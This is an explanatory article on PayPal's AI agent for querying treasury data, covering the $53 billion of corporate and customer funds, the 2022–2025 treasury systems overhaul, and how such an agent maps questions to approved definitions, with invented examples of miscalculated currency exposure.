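# PayPal's AI agent for treasury operations covering $53 billion

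## What was reported, and what the $53 billion is

PayPal has an AI agent that lets its treasury staff type questions in ordinary language about the money they manage and get back figures and charts. The treasury is the department that manages the company's cash, bank accounts, funding, investments and currency risk. It looks after about $53 billion, roughly three quarters of which is money PayPal holds for its users, such as the balances in their PayPal accounts.

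An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it can use over several steps to carry out a request. A language model on its own has no access to this morning's bank balances, but one connected to a company's financial data can look up the answer to a typed question and write up the result. *Inside PayPal's treasury transformation* (Buchholz, 2026) describes PayPal's agent as a layer over the treasury's data. Staff can ask it questions and have it build dashboards (pages of charts and figures) on demand. The article gives two examples of what they ask for: the company's exposure in a particular jurisdiction over a particular period, and the risk profile of the investment portfolio. "Exposure" could mean several things, from foreign currency to deposits with local banks, and the article has no sample answer that would show which is meant.

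The agent became news on 16 November 2026, when PYMNTS, a news site for the payments industry, published *PayPal Tracks $53 Billion in Treasury Cash With an AI Agent* (2026). According to the story's summary, employees use the agent to analyse cash positions, currency exposure and financial risks. "Treasury data" could reasonably include cash positions, though they are not among Buchholz's examples.

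The agent was running before July, months before PYMNTS reported on it in November. PYMNTS drew on Buchholz's Deutsche Bank case study, dated 1 July 2026, which lists the agent as "already operational". Buchholz gives no launch date, so it is unclear how long the agent had been running by then. In 2025 PayPal asked its treasury staff to name their most cumbersome processes and suggest where AI could help, and many of the department's AI projects grew out of the staff's ideas. A start in late 2025 or early 2026 would fit with that, but nothing links this agent to the request.

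The November headline is also less precise than the case study about what the agent does with the money. Buchholz mentions the sums when describing what the whole department has to manage, and never says how much of that the agent covers, though it may cover all of it. Either way, the $53 billion is the amount the treasury is responsible for. The case study gives no example of the agent holding, investing or moving money, and neither the headline nor the PYMNTS summary includes one.

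Buchholz sorts the treasury's AI into two groups: assistants that help employees with daily tasks such as reviewing documents, and "agentic" AI that can instruct other systems and start tasks in them. The conversational agent is in the second group, but the article describes it being used only to ask questions and make charts. The "agentic" label better fits another agent, for opening and closing bank accounts, which PayPal was still designing in July. The safest reading is that the conversational agent retrieves and displays data. It is unclear whether it also has permission to change anything.

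All of this information comes from PayPal. Buchholz wrote the case study for *flow*, a Deutsche Bank publication, from an interview with Can Balcioglu, PayPal's Group Treasurer. Balcioglu runs the department, started the overhaul that the article praises, and calls himself a heavy user of AI. By his count, Deutsche Bank has worked for PayPal for almost 20 years, and in January 2026 the two companies expanded the relationship into a global mandate. PayPal announced that the bank would handle more of its settlements and payouts to merchants in the United States, start handling withdrawals and collections there, and also support it in Europe and Asia-Pacific. The case study closes with a section on that mandate and Balcioglu's compliments on the bank's service. A bank has little reason to publish anything awkward about a client of this size, and the article quotes nobody from outside PayPal.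 The PYMNTS story is not independent confirmation, at least where it repeats the case study.

The account may still be true, but nobody outside PayPal can easily test what the agent does. The money is much easier to check, because PayPal's shares trade on Nasdaq and the company has to file its balance sheet with the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter.

### The two pools of money

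The $53 billion that Balcioglu's department manages consists of about $13.5 billion of PayPal's own corporate cash and $39.5 billion of customer funds, which PayPal holds for its users. The case study doesn't date either figure, but both match PayPal's accounts for 31 March 2026. PayPal's first-quarter results list $13.5 billion in cash, cash equivalents and investments on that date (PayPal, 2026), and its quarterly filing lists $39,501 million under "Funds receivable and customer accounts" (PayPal, 2026).

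The table below compares those March figures with the figures for the end of 2025 and 30 June 2026, both from PayPal's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). The December column is the year-end balance sheet for PayPal's 2025 annual report. The two total rows are sums of the lines above them.

| $ million | 31 Dec 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | 8,049 | 6,977 | 8,306 |
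| Short-term investments | 2,373 | 2,365 | 2,950 |
| Long-term investments | 4,330 | 4,125 | 4,009 |
| **Corporate cash, as the case study uses the term** | **14,752** | **13,467** | **15,265** |
| Funds receivable and customer accounts | 38,198 | 39,501 | 39,743 |
| **Both pools** | **52,950** | **52,968** | **55,008** |

Between December and March, corporate cash fell by $1.3 billion and customer funds rose by the same amount, so the total barely changed. The match is presumably a coincidence, because the two pools change for different reasons. PayPal's own cash falls when the company spends, and it spent $1.5 billion on share buybacks in the first quarter. Customer funds rise and fall as users pay money in and take it out.

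By the end of June, corporate cash had risen by $1.8 billion despite another $1.5 billion of share purchases. PayPal's borrowing was enough to account for the increase, as its debt rose from $11.6 billion at the end of March to $13.4 billion three months later. The two pools therefore came to $55 billion on the day before the case study appeared, and the $53 billion figure was more than seven months old by the time of the November headline. The difference matters little, because sums like these move by a billion or two in any quarter. Customer balances in particular have been steady for years, at between $36.1 billion and $38.9 billion at every year-end from 2021 to 2025, according to balance sheets on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings.

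The word "cash" is a bigger problem than the date. Of the $13.5 billion of corporate "cash" in March, only $7.0 billion was cash or cash equivalents. The other $6.5 billion was investments, most of them long-term, and PayPal could not convert all of them to cash at short notice. The long-term investments include stakes in funds that try to widen access to capital in underserved communities. PayPal valued those stakes at $193 million in June.

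An even smaller share of the customer pool is cash. Part of the pool is "funds receivable", which is money on its way to PayPal that has not arrived, such as a card payment that the card network has yet to settle. OpenCapital's *Funds receivable*, a page on a financial data site, lists this part at $8.13 billion for the end of March, which leaves about $31.4 billion in customer accounts. Much of that is invested too. In June PayPal counted $13.7 billion of the $39.7 billion customer pool as cash or restricted cash (cash that a company holds but may not spend freely). Across both pools, cash and restricted cash made up $22.0 billion of $55.0 billion, or 40%.

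In June, PayPal owed its customers $41,743 million, listed on the balance sheet as the liability "Funds payable and amounts due to customers". That is exactly $2,000 million more than the matching asset line, and the gap was the same in December. Such a round, steady difference looks deliberate rather than a result of payment timing, though PayPal does not explain it on the face of the balance sheet.

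These distinctions matter for an agent that takes questions in ordinary language. If an employee asks how much customer money there was at the end of June 2026, the agent could correctly answer $13.7 billion (cash), $39.7 billion (assets) or $41.7 billion (debts). An employee who gets one of these figures without its definition can easily mistake it for another.

### What the treasury does with it

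In most companies the treasury is a back office that keeps enough money in the right accounts to pay staff and suppliers, borrows when the company runs short, invests what is left over, and limits the damage that exchange rates can do to profits. PayPal's treasury does all of this. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $3.1 billion on its own shares, paid $252 million in dividends and borrowed $1.8 billion more than it repaid, and its treasury had to have the cash ready for each payment.

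Balcioglu told Buchholz that his team is nonetheless closer to the business than most. That is because PayPal's business is moving money. In 2025 the company had 439 million active users and processed payments worth $1.79 trillion. In the third quarter of 2026 the volume was $487.1 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PayPal Q3 2026* (2026), or more than $5 billion a day. Much of that money never sits in a PayPal balance, but the treasury must have funds ready in the right currency and legal entity whenever users make withdrawals.

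A worldwide cash total can look comfortable while one subsidiary is short. PayPal operates through regulated legal entities in different countries, and cash in one is not automatically available to another. Moving it can require a formal step such as a dividend. During 2025 the treasury tested PayPal's own stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, for payments within the group, including a dividend from Singapore to the United States that cleared in hours. Buchholz reports that a bank transfer would typically have taken several days, during which neither entity could have used the money.

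Currencies are a second complication, because the treasury supports trading and pricing in over 160 currency pairs, such as euros into yen. Its currency team has two jobs, and most corporate treasuries have only the first.

The team's first job is to protect PayPal's own results from currency movements. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $7.1 billion of its $17.0 billion of revenue outside the United States. Some of that revenue is in foreign currencies, and it is worth fewer dollars when those currencies fall. The team therefore takes out hedges, contracts that offset part or all of an exposure. PayPal recorded $424 million of unrealised losses on hedges of future cash flows in the first half of 2025, and $211 million of gains in the first half of 2026. A loss is not necessarily bad news, because a working hedge loses money when the income it protects gains value, so a hedge figure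 can mislead if it is given without the exposure it offsets.

The currency team's second job is to support the pricing of customers' currency conversions and the trading behind it. When a shopper in Germany pays a seller in the United States, for example, PayPal quotes an exchange rate and has to supply the dollars. An error in the team's figures could therefore affect the rates customers pay as well as PayPal's own accounts.

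Two calculations run through all of this work. The first is the cash position, which is how much money is available, in which account, entity and currency, at a given time:

cash position = opening balance + expected receipts − expected payments

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a subsidiary's euro account opens the day with €40 million, expects €25 million from card networks and has to pay €52 million to merchants. Its position at the end of the day is €13 million. If €20 million of the expected receipts slips to the next morning, the position becomes minus €7 million, and the treasury has to find the money before the payments go out. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are difficult because the opening balances come from many banks and the receipts and payments may be partly forecasts.

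The second calculation is the net currency exposure, the amount whose value to the company still changes with the exchange rate once it has counted its hedges:

net exposure = foreign-currency assets − foreign-currency liabilities, adjusted for hedges

A company with €900 million of assets and €650 million of liabilities in euros has an exposure of €250 million. If it has contracts to sell €200 million at a fixed rate, €50 million remains, and a 10% fall in the euro costs it the equivalent of €5 million instead of €25 million. This calculation covers only what is already on the balance sheet. Revenue that a company expects but has not yet earned is also an exposure, so "What is our euro exposure?" has more than one right answer. Balcioglu's team hedges both kinds of exposure.

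The inputs for both calculations belong in a treasury management system (TMS), software that records balances, payments, bank accounts and currency contracts. PayPal had one when Balcioglu became Group Treasurer in 2022, but his staff used only a fraction of it and did much of the work in spreadsheets. An agent installed that year would have had very little data to query.

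## Replacing spreadsheets with one treasury system, 2022 to 2025

PayPal had already reorganised its treasury once, by 2016. Before that, the treasury ran 18 separate cash pools, hedged currencies in the names of 25 legal entities and had to ask each entity's board to approve routine transactions, according to Treasury Today's *PayPal, Highly Commended, Best Liquidity Management Solution* (2016). PayPal then put its international cash, investments, currency hedging and internal lending under a new treasury centre in Luxembourg, and authorised treasury staff to carry out standard transactions for more than 60 entities. Treasury Today listed much better visibility of the company's cash among the benefits.

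The new centre simplified the company's structure, but the treasury still used several separate software systems. EuroFinance's *Getting the most out of treasury technology* lists the software PayPal used in 2021, based on a conference talk by PayPal's assistant treasurer, Haomiao Zhang. Quantum, a treasury management system from the software company FIS, handled daily operations. Currency trades went through two other products, FXall and Reval. PayPal managed investments in a separate FIS system and bank accounts in another, called eBAM.

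The treasury also had large projects that had little to do with its software, and two of them were due in November 2023, according to Treasury Today's *Treasury innovation and strategic transformation pay off at PayPal* (2024). One prepared the sale of PayPal's European buy-now-pay-later loans to an outside investor, which freed $1.8 billion on the balance sheet. The other set up a separate British company after Brexit. Both required new bank accounts and a new cash structure in Europe, so the accounts were changing while the treasury was trying to organize its records of them. The two projects earned PayPal a "highly commended" in the magazine's 2024 awards.

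### The 2022 review

Balcioglu ordered a review of the treasury's systems when he took over in 2022. Besides the heavy reliance on spreadsheets, it found that most of the controls were manual, he told Buchholz. He estimates that staff were using between 10% and 20% of what the treasury management system could do, but doesn't explain how he counted. That is low for software that was supposed to run the department, even though no company needs every function of such a system.

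PayPal had a good reason for buying each specialist tool, but each one added another set of records to reconcile with the rest. If a currency contract is recorded in the trading tool, the accounts and a spreadsheet, someone has to check that all three agree and find out which is wrong when they don't.

PayPal hired two treasury technology specialists, Mohammad Mirza from GE and Deepa Palamuttam from Intel. According to EuroFinance's *Roadmaps to results*, Palamuttam told a conference that she began by asking the engineers for a diagram of how the treasury's systems fitted together, and found that nobody had a complete one. She also found that staff had set up bots, small programs that imitate a person's clicks and typing, to do work the treasury management system could already do. The supplier's demonstration of the system showed that ticking a box would make one of the bots unnecessary.

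Palamuttam says she wanted to fix what was broken before turning to AI or to APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Within two years the team had merged two treasury management systems into one. The article doesn't name either system, but the one PayPal kept is probably Quantum. In a job advert, *Treasury Technology Specialist*, PayPal asks for experience with Quantum and makes the new employee responsible for its data links. The advert is undated but describes PayPal as more than 25 years old, so it is from 2024 or later.

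### The overhaul, step by step

Buchholz calls the overhaul a multi-year project and doesn't date the individual steps. The most basic step was to calculate cash positions the same way in every region, inside the treasury management system. This let PayPal retire 90 spreadsheets and save about 1,700 hours a year.

Saving 1,700 hours a year is modest for a department that looks after $53 billion. It is roughly 0.8 of one person's full-time working year of about 2,080 hours. Spread over 90 spreadsheets, it is about 19 hours each per year, or 22 minutes a week. Palamuttam puts the saving at about 3,500 hours a year. The two figures may be compatible, since Buchholz ties the 1,700 hours to cash positioning alone and Palamuttam seems to be talking about the whole programme, but neither explains how PayPal measured the time.

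For an agent, the common method matters more than the hours saved. Suppose the Singapore team counts a card payment as cash when the customer pays, and the Luxembourg team counts it when the money arrives. A person who knows both spreadsheets can adjust for the difference, but software that adds the two totals will produce a plausible, incorrect number.

PayPal then added payments data to its forecasts. In Deutsche Bank's *Navigating Tomorrow's Treasury landscape* (2024), Balcioglu said that customers increasingly want their money at once, at any hour, while many of the payments PayPal receives from banks and card processors still wait for banks to process them in batches on working days. The treasury has to cover the gap, and it can only estimate the gap if it knows what customers are buying and withdrawing.

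Palamuttam's team split the work into two forecasts. The corporate cash forecast uses accounting records of bills and invoices, plus data on investments and borrowing. The payment flow forecast is harder, and the team began by forecasting two weeks ahead. It uses machine learning to detect when merchants, or the banks that process card payments for them, are paying earlier or later than usual. This is an older kind of AI that finds statistical patterns and doesn't need a language model.

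Some of this work may have continued into 2026. When Palamuttam spoke, the corporate forecasting tool was still weeks from going live and the long-range forecast of payment flows was unfinished. EuroFinance's report of her talk is undated, but it and an April 2026 article both name the 11th conference in the same series. In the April article, one of her colleagues says a 2025 project took place "last year". If both articles name the right conference, she spoke in early 2026.

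Buchholz reports that the payments data raised the accuracy of cash positioning to more than 99%, but she gives no earlier figure and doesn't define accuracy. It could mean how close the predicted total comes to the actual total, but this measure can hide large errors. If one account ends the day €20 million above its forecast and another €20 million below, the total is exactly right even though both forecasts are wrong. That would be a serious failure at PayPal, where one entity can't freely use another's cash. Accuracy could also mean the share of accounts that end the day within some tolerance of the forecast, in which case 99% accuracy would still leave ten of every 1,000 accounts outside it. The time horizon matters too, because this afternoon's balance is much easier to predict than next week's. If an agent repeats a forecast without its definition of accuracy and its horizon, the person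 asking can't tell how far to rely on it.

PayPal also moved its currency derivatives, the contracts it uses as hedges, from a separate system into the treasury management system. The team tried the move on a small scale first and never had to pause trading. A pause would have been costly because PayPal converts customers' money all day, and would have left the company's own exposures without new hedges. The separate system may have been Reval, given what Zhang said in 2021, but Buchholz doesn't name it.

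A program without access to the hedges can badly overstate net currency exposure, by a factor of five in the earlier euro example. Having the hedges in the main system removes that source of error, though it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Accounts, wires and the data lake

PayPal has roughly 1,000 bank accounts. Zhang said in 2021 that the company had introduced electronic bank account management (eBAM) to keep its account details in one place as its "source of truth", but was not using the part that communicates with banks electronically. Balcioglu's team later implemented bank account management again, with automated reconciliation. Buchholz says it is now a "true system of record", which suggests that the earlier version was not.

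A reliable list of accounts shows each account's bank, legal entity, country and currency. Without it, no program can work out how much cash PayPal has in, say, Brazil. A treasury also can't know what share of its accounts it sees unless it knows how many there are.

Automated cash visibility rose from 78% to nearly 100%. Buchholz doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to accounts or money. If it refers to accounts, about 220 of the 1,000 were missing from the automatic feed at the start, and staff presumably had to look up the balances on bank websites or ask for them. If it refers to money, the missing accounts could have been many small ones or a few large ones. Either way, this is probably the most important improvement for the agent, because a total for 780 accounts would give the reader no sign that the other 220 were missing.

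A "visible" balance may also be out of date. Many companies get their balances from statements that banks send at the end of each day. Palamuttam said PayPal was close to concluding that direct connections might be worthwhile for one or two of its main banks, but perhaps not for all of them. Most balances may therefore be hours old when an employee asks about them. This delay could matter a great deal for a payment that has to leave in 20 minutes, though it is harmless for a monthly report.

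PayPal sends about 3,000 wires a month, which are transfers between banks, often for large sums. After the overhaul, 80% went through "straight-through processing", meaning that nobody had to retype or correct anything. The other 600 or so still needed a person, which is nearly 30 every working day. Buchholz doesn't give the earlier rate. She also doesn't say whether a wire counts as automated when an employee has to approve it, or whether the remaining 600 are the awkward small ones or the largest. The team removed some checks it considered redundant, but she doesn't specify which.

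Automated wires also make treasury questions easier to answer. A standard process records the same fields for every payment, so software can match each one to the forecast and the bank statement. A payment entered by hand may show up late or without the reference that explains its purpose.

The remaining step was to bring the data together. Buchholz lists moving treasury data to the cloud among the conditions for using AI at scale, but she doesn't describe the database. Palamuttam describes a data lake, a central store that takes in data from many systems mostly in its original form. About eight or nine systems feed it, including those for trading and currencies, and staff build dashboards from it with whatever tool they like. The corporate cash forecast uses Microsoft's Power BI.

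PayPal ended up with one main treasury management system and several others, with a shared copy of their data in a data lake. That is enough for an agent, which needs one place to find data more than it needs one piece of software. However, a data lake can hold eight versions of a "balance", and copying them there doesn't settle which one to use for a given question.

The dashboards also make it harder to judge what the agent adds. Palamuttam warned that users often want attractive new dashboards when an existing system could give the same result, "maybe not in a fancy way". PayPal's staff could already make their own charts from the lake. The agent presumably makes this quicker, particularly for people who don't know the tools, but Buchholz doesn't compare the two methods.

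Most treasury management systems are not designed to handle stablecoins, Balcioglu told Buchholz. But in the 2025 pilot, PayPal used its own stablecoin to move $1 billion between five of its entities on three continents from August to October, a spokesperson told Weiss (2025) for *PayPal CEO Alex Chriss says stablecoins will be key*. Kammy Tsang, PayPal's head of global cash management, said in EuroFinance's *Stablecoins, AI and the shape of treasury to come* (2026) that a small team had done the work in "under a few hours".

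### Who gets the credit

Buchholz attributes the gains in spreadsheets, hours, visibility and wires to the infrastructure project, not the conversational agent. She turns to AI only afterwards, "with the groundwork complete", and gives no figures for the agent's hours saved, error rate or number of users.

The treasury management system replaced the 90 spreadsheets, using functions PayPal had mostly left unused. Someone who reads only the top of PYMNTS's November story could reasonably conclude that a chatbot replaced them, because the headline is about an AI agent and the figures appear in the summary below it. The summary credits the figures to PayPal's "broader treasury overhaul", but it leaves out that the 1,700 hours are a yearly saving and attributes them to the overhaul as a whole instead of to cash positioning.

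The overhaul still supports the claim that staff can use the agent to question treasury data in ordinary language. That claim is much more plausible than it would have been in 2022, because PayPal now has a fairly complete set of data to question.

### The awards

PayPal's treasury won two industry awards in 2026. Treasury Today, a trade publication, named it the overall winner for best treasury solution in the Americas at its Adam Smith Awards. Another trade publication, Treasury Management International (TMI), named it Treasury Team of the Year, according to Buchholz.

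The Adam Smith Awards drew 635 nominations from 42 countries, and judges evaluated each submission, as Treasury Today's *Adam Smith Awards 2026* (2026) reports. The submissions are written entries. Treasury Today's *Showcasing excellence in treasury* (2026) tells future entrants that they will have to write around 1,000 words, that judges look for innovation, teamwork and quantified benefits, and that compelling human stories help. The magazine doesn't mention any inspection of the winner's systems or audit of its figures. The award is therefore some evidence that experienced people found PayPal's description impressive compared with other companies' descriptions, but it doesn't independently confirm the 99% or the 1,700 hours.

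J.P. Morgan also seems to have nominated PayPal. The bank says it nominated three of the four winners and runners-up in the Americas category, and PayPal is among the three clients it lists there. It was also PayPal's partner in the 2024 entry. Banks benefit from this kind of publicity, as Deutsche Bank does from its case study. TMI accepts nominations from companies, their banks and their suppliers, at least under its 2025 rules, and it automatically considers any case study it has published in the previous year.

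Neither award is evidence that the agent works well. The Adam Smith Awards had a separate AI category in 2026, which Microsoft won. PayPal's history also gives some reason for caution about awards for cash visibility. Its Luxembourg project was commended in 2016 partly for letting the treasury see its cash. PayPal's payments then grew from $282 billion in 2015 to $1.79 trillion in 2025. The later overhaul started with 78% of cash visible, so the treasury had either lost sight of some of its cash since the commendation or never seen all of it.

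## How the conversational agent turns a question into an answer

No public source seems to describe the design of the treasury's conversational agent or name its language model or supplier. But PayPal has published a fair amount about another data agent, which thousands of its employees use, and the general method behind such agents is well documented.

The requests Buchholz mentions, for exposure in a jurisdiction and for the risk profile of the investments, suggest what the treasury agent must be able to do. To show exposure in one country over a period, software has to select records by country and date and add them up, which requires a database query and not just a document search. The agent therefore presumably writes queries itself or passes requests to software that does.

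The investment example is harder, because a portfolio has no single "risk profile". The term could cover the credit ratings of the bonds, the share of the money lent to any one borrower, or how far the portfolio would fall in value if interest rates rose by a percentage point. Either someone at PayPal has decided what that dashboard shows, or the language model selects its contents each time. If the model selects them, two employees could get different dashboards from the same words. Credit ratings also come from outside the company. Buchholz says that PayPal's agentic tools connect to external sources as well as treasury systems, but he doesn't say which sources this agent can use.

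### PayPal's company-wide data agent

On 23 April, PayPal (2026) announced that thousands of employees, from data scientists to customer success managers, could query company data in ordinary language. They no longer needed to know SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or to ask another team for help.

PayPal first had to bring its data together. According to Iyer and Walia (2026), in *PayPal's historically large data migration is the foundation for its gen AI*, the company had about 400 petabytes (400 million gigabytes) in a dozen separate systems, partly because it had bought companies such as Venmo and Braintree. It moved more than 300 petabytes to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse (a central database for analyzing data from many systems), and shut down about a quarter of the computing jobs that ran on the old systems. Iyer and Walia, both data executives at PayPal, say queries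 now run 2.5 to 10 times as fast.

The treasury's own records are comparatively small. A thousand bank accounts with one closing balance a day would produce 365,000 rows a year, which fit on a single Excel sheet. The treasury gains more from easier access to the company's payments data. It is unclear whether the treasury's cloud data is in BigQuery.

The shared warehouse, like the treasury's data lake, didn't establish which version of a figure to use. Google Cloud's *PayPal secures and scales governed conversational analytics with Looker, MCP* gives "revenue" and "active users" as examples of figures that teams might calculate differently. PayPal addressed this with Looker, Google's software for business reports. Looker's semantic layer is a set of approved definitions that software uses to calculate each business figure. Analysts write these definitions in a language called LookML.

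PayPal connects a language model to Looker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to data and software tools. An employee types a question into Claude Desktop, an app for Anthropic's Claude models. Google Cloud gives the example of asking for the total payment volume in the UK last quarter. Claude sends a request through an MCP server to Looker, which translates it into SQL and queries the database.

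In the standard set-up described in Google's *Looker using MCP*, the user saves a client ID and a secret, in effect a username and password, in a configuration file. Anyone who obtained that file could log in with them. PayPal forbids storing credentials this way, so its engineers wrote a script that fetches them from Looker and puts them in an encrypted vault. The employee installs the tool with one click and never sees the credentials.

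PayPal runs the MCP server in its own hub, behind a layer that monitors and records what passes through. This arrangement should let an auditor trace a figure back to the request that produced it. PayPal says it ensures interactions are audited, but doesn't say who audits them or how often. Google Cloud's *Looker-managed MCP server* describes a Google-hosted alternative that was still in preview.

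The published results are vague. Google Cloud lists "over 5,000 users" as an achievement, but the same page gives 5,000 as the number PayPal planned for, so the figure may count people with access rather than people who regularly ask questions. PayPal says answers take minutes instead of hours. One of its directors puts the gain at "more than 50%", though cutting two hours to ten minutes, for example, would be a reduction of more than 90%.

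The sources found do not link this company-wide agent to the treasury's, but both answer typed questions and help build dashboards. Balcioglu told Buchholz that his team benefits from PayPal's investments in AI tools and from a lot of internal technical support. It would be natural for the treasury to reuse what the company had already built.

There are also reasons to doubt that the agent runs on Looker. The treasury's corporate cash forecast uses a rival product, Microsoft's Power BI. An undated PayPal job advert, *Sr Analyst, Treasury*, lists skill with Power BI or something comparable, and experience with a treasury management system such as Quantum or Kyriba, though a job advert is weak evidence of what an agent runs on. The treasury could also have bought an agent from a supplier of treasury software. Kyriba, for example, sells one called TAI (Kyriba, 2025).

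The company-wide agent uses Claude, but the treasury may use a different model. PayPal's developers can choose between Claude, Google's Gemini and open-source models through one shared layer, according to another customer story, Google Cloud's *PayPal*. The security rules are more likely to apply to the treasury too, since a company that forbids unencrypted credentials for sales data would presumably also forbid them for bank balances.

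### Free-form SQL and approved definitions

The main design choice in such an agent is how much of the query the language model writes. With free-form SQL, the model gets the names of the tables and columns and writes the whole query. Suppose an employee asks for the company's exposure to the Brazilian real on 30 June, and the database has a table called "positions". The model might write this:

```sql
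SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM positions
WHERE currency = 'BRL'
  AND position_date = '2026-06-30';
```

The query is valid and will return a number. Whether the number is right depends on how the table stores amounts. If debts and currency sales are negative numbers, the sum is correct. If every amount is positive and another column marks it as an asset, a liability or a hedge, the query adds the company's debts to its assets, and the database gives no error message.

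Every column name in this example is correct, but the model lacks information about the table that treasury staff may never have written down. Bad queries can also come from models guessing at column names, which is the cause Google Cloud gives.

A semantic layer contains a predefined calculation for "net exposure", including which amounts to subtract. The model only has to choose that definition and fill in the currency and date. It sends Looker a short structured list of fields, filters, sort order and row limit. Looker then writes the SQL, and the same request produces the same calculation whoever makes it. Google Cloud credits this design for the "near 100%" accuracy it claims for PayPal's agent.

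The definitions have to be clear enough for a model to choose between them. In its training slides *Conversational Analytics in Looker*, Google Cloud recommends having one field per concept, stating the unit, listing common synonyms and avoiding names as general as "Date". A treasury would have to be just as careful, because a bank statement can show both the date the bank recorded a payment and the date from which the money counts towards the balance, and the two may fall in different months.

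The slides also recommend "golden queries", which are sample questions paired with verified queries. One example pairs a question about the top five customers this month with a query that includes only customers in California, perhaps because the filter was left in from a demonstration. An agent that copied this pattern would leave out every customer outside California, and its answer would still look like a normal list of five names.

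A semantic layer also has drawbacks. Someone has to maintain it, and it helps little with questions that nobody anticipated. If a bank seemed about to fail, the treasurer would want to know about every deposit, hedge and incoming payment connected with it, and free-form SQL might be the only quick way to find out. A mistake in an approved definition also affects everyone who uses it, and it is harder to notice because colleagues who compare their answers will find that they agree.

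PayPal has also tested letting the AI write definitions. In early pilots, developers described the chart they wanted and the AI generated the LookML and the chart code, which cut the time to build complex dashboards from hours to minutes. This is useful as long as someone who knows the subject reviews the new definitions, because without that review the semantic layer offers little more protection than free-form SQL.

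### From the question to the answer

Google Cloud divides the work of Looker's own agent into five steps: recognise what the user wants, match it to the definitions, build a query, run it and choose a chart, and write a summary. A treasury agent needs a permission check before these steps and a check of the result before the summary. This section describes the general method, but PayPal hasn't confirmed that its treasury agent works this way.

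The agent should access only data that the person asking may see. Looker's agent uses the employee's existing permissions, which an administrator can narrow further (Kuzma and Grinevskaja, 2025, *Chat with confidence*), so someone may be able to view two datasets but use the agent on only one. For agents that connect through MCP, every tool is off until an administrator turns it on (Google Cloud, *Admin settings*).

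Permissions that protect data can also distort totals. If an employee in Singapore can see only the Asian entities and asks for the company's total cash, the database may return the Asian total. The answer needs to make clear that the total covers only those entities.

To interpret a question, the agent has to work out which figure the employee wants, for which entities and currencies, and on what date. "Our exposure in Brazil" could mean everything the Brazilian subsidiary owns and owes, or everything the whole group owns and owes in Brazilian reais. These can differ because the Brazilian subsidiary may hold dollars and a group company in Luxembourg may hold reais.

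Default settings can fill some of the gaps, but they have to suit the data. Google Cloud suggests using the last 30 days when a question about orders gives no dates. The same default could produce a badly wrong answer for bank balances. If an account holds €10 million every evening for 30 days, a query that adds up the daily balances will return €300 million instead of €10 million. The sensible default for a balance is the latest available one.

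Follow-up questions bring another risk because the agent uses the earlier conversation to interpret them. This lets an employee ask about Brazil and then type only "and Mexico?". But if an earlier question excluded customer funds, the agent may keep excluding them after the employee has forgotten about the exclusion.

An agent connected to Looker starts by retrieving the available measures (figures it can calculate) and dimensions (categories such as country or date), according to *MCP Support For Looker With MCP Toolbox*, a post on a Google forum. *Looker in Assistant* describes how the assistant from Glean, another company, uses an existing report if one matches the requested measure, grouping, filters and time range, and otherwise builds a new query. This would suit a treasury well, since people have probably been using the saved report for months and would have noticed if it was badly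 wrong.

The agent matches the employee's words to the values in the database, so that a question about "Brazil" finds records marked "BR", and Looker writes the SQL query that the database runs. The database should do all the arithmetic, because it adds balances reliably and a language model can make mistakes when it adds them up in its own text. Google's tools also let the agent retrieve the SQL behind a query, so an analyst who doubts a figure can read how the database produced it.

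Google Cloud's five steps include no separate check of the result, though the same slides list "reason and reflect" among the agent's capabilities. Asking the model to review its own answer may catch a careless summary, but it won't help much if the number from the database is wrong. A program with fixed rules is better for that because it can test whether every legal entity is present, all the balances are from the same day, and the total agrees with the treasury management system.

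The agent should give the number and explain what it covers. A good answer to the exposure question might read: "Net exposure to the Brazilian real at the close of 30 June was 5 million reais, after hedges. This covers all three entities that hold reais and uses closing bank balances." An employee can spot a wrong date or a missing entity in that answer, and a link to the query would let an analyst check the rest. One sample instruction in Google Cloud's slides calls for an extremely brief answer, with the number and then one sentence on its business impact. In a treasury, that format would leave out the details the reader most needs, though it may suit a sales director.

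### A worked example: exposure to the Brazilian real

The following example is invented and uses none of PayPal's figures. A company has assets of 120 million Brazilian reais and liabilities of 95 million. It also has a hedge, a contract to sell 20 million reais at a fixed rate. The hedge reduces the exposure, so the calculation is:

120 − 95 − 20 = 5 million reais

Now suppose the software adds the hedge instead of subtracting it:

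120 − 95 + 20 = 45 million reais

The sign of a sale is easy to get wrong because one system may record it as −20, while another records it as 20 with the word "sell" in a separate column. If the language model writes free-form SQL, it can introduce the error in the query. With a semantic layer, the error is more likely to be in the layer's definition or in the data that feeds it.

The wrong answer is nine times too large. A treasurer who believed it might sell another 45 million reais to bring the exposure to zero, which would leave the true exposure at −40 million. A 10% rise in the real would then cost the company the equivalent of 4 million reais. If the treasurer had done nothing, a 10% movement in either direction would have changed the company's position by only half a million reais.

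The table shows how other errors could affect the same example. The last row is about a different question, how much cash the company has in reais.

| Error | Where it enters | Answer, in millions of reais | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign on the hedge | Writing the query, or the definition itself | 45 instead of 5 | A rule that selling reais must lower the exposure |
| Stale bank balance | Running the query on old data | 17 instead of 5 | Compare the times of the bank balances and the liabilities |
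| Missing entity | Checking permissions, or running the query on incomplete data | 20 instead of 5 | Compare the entities in the result with the full list |
| Wrong date | Interpreting the question | 25 instead of 5 | State the date in the answer, so the employee can correct it |
| Ambiguous "cash" | Selecting the definition | 50, 80 or 120 | Ask which meaning the employee intends |

The stale balance causes errors because the data arrives at different times. Suppose the company pays a bill of 12 million reais. Its assets and liabilities both fall by 12 million, so its exposure is still 5 million. But if the accounting system records the payment at once and the bank balance doesn't update until the next morning, the agent will subtract liabilities of 83 million from assets of 120 million and get an exposure of 17 million after the hedge. Both figures were correct when recorded, but combining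 them gives the wrong exposure.

In the missing-entity case, a small subsidiary owes 15 million reais and has no assets in that currency. Leaving it out reduces the liabilities to 80 million and raises the exposure to 20 million.

The system could use the wrong date because of time zones. At 9 a.m. on 30 June in Singapore, it is still the evening of 29 June in California. If the company took out its hedge on 30 June and an employee in Singapore asks that morning for "today's" exposure, a system running on California time will leave out the hedge and return 25 million. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because 25 million is the correct figure for 29 June.

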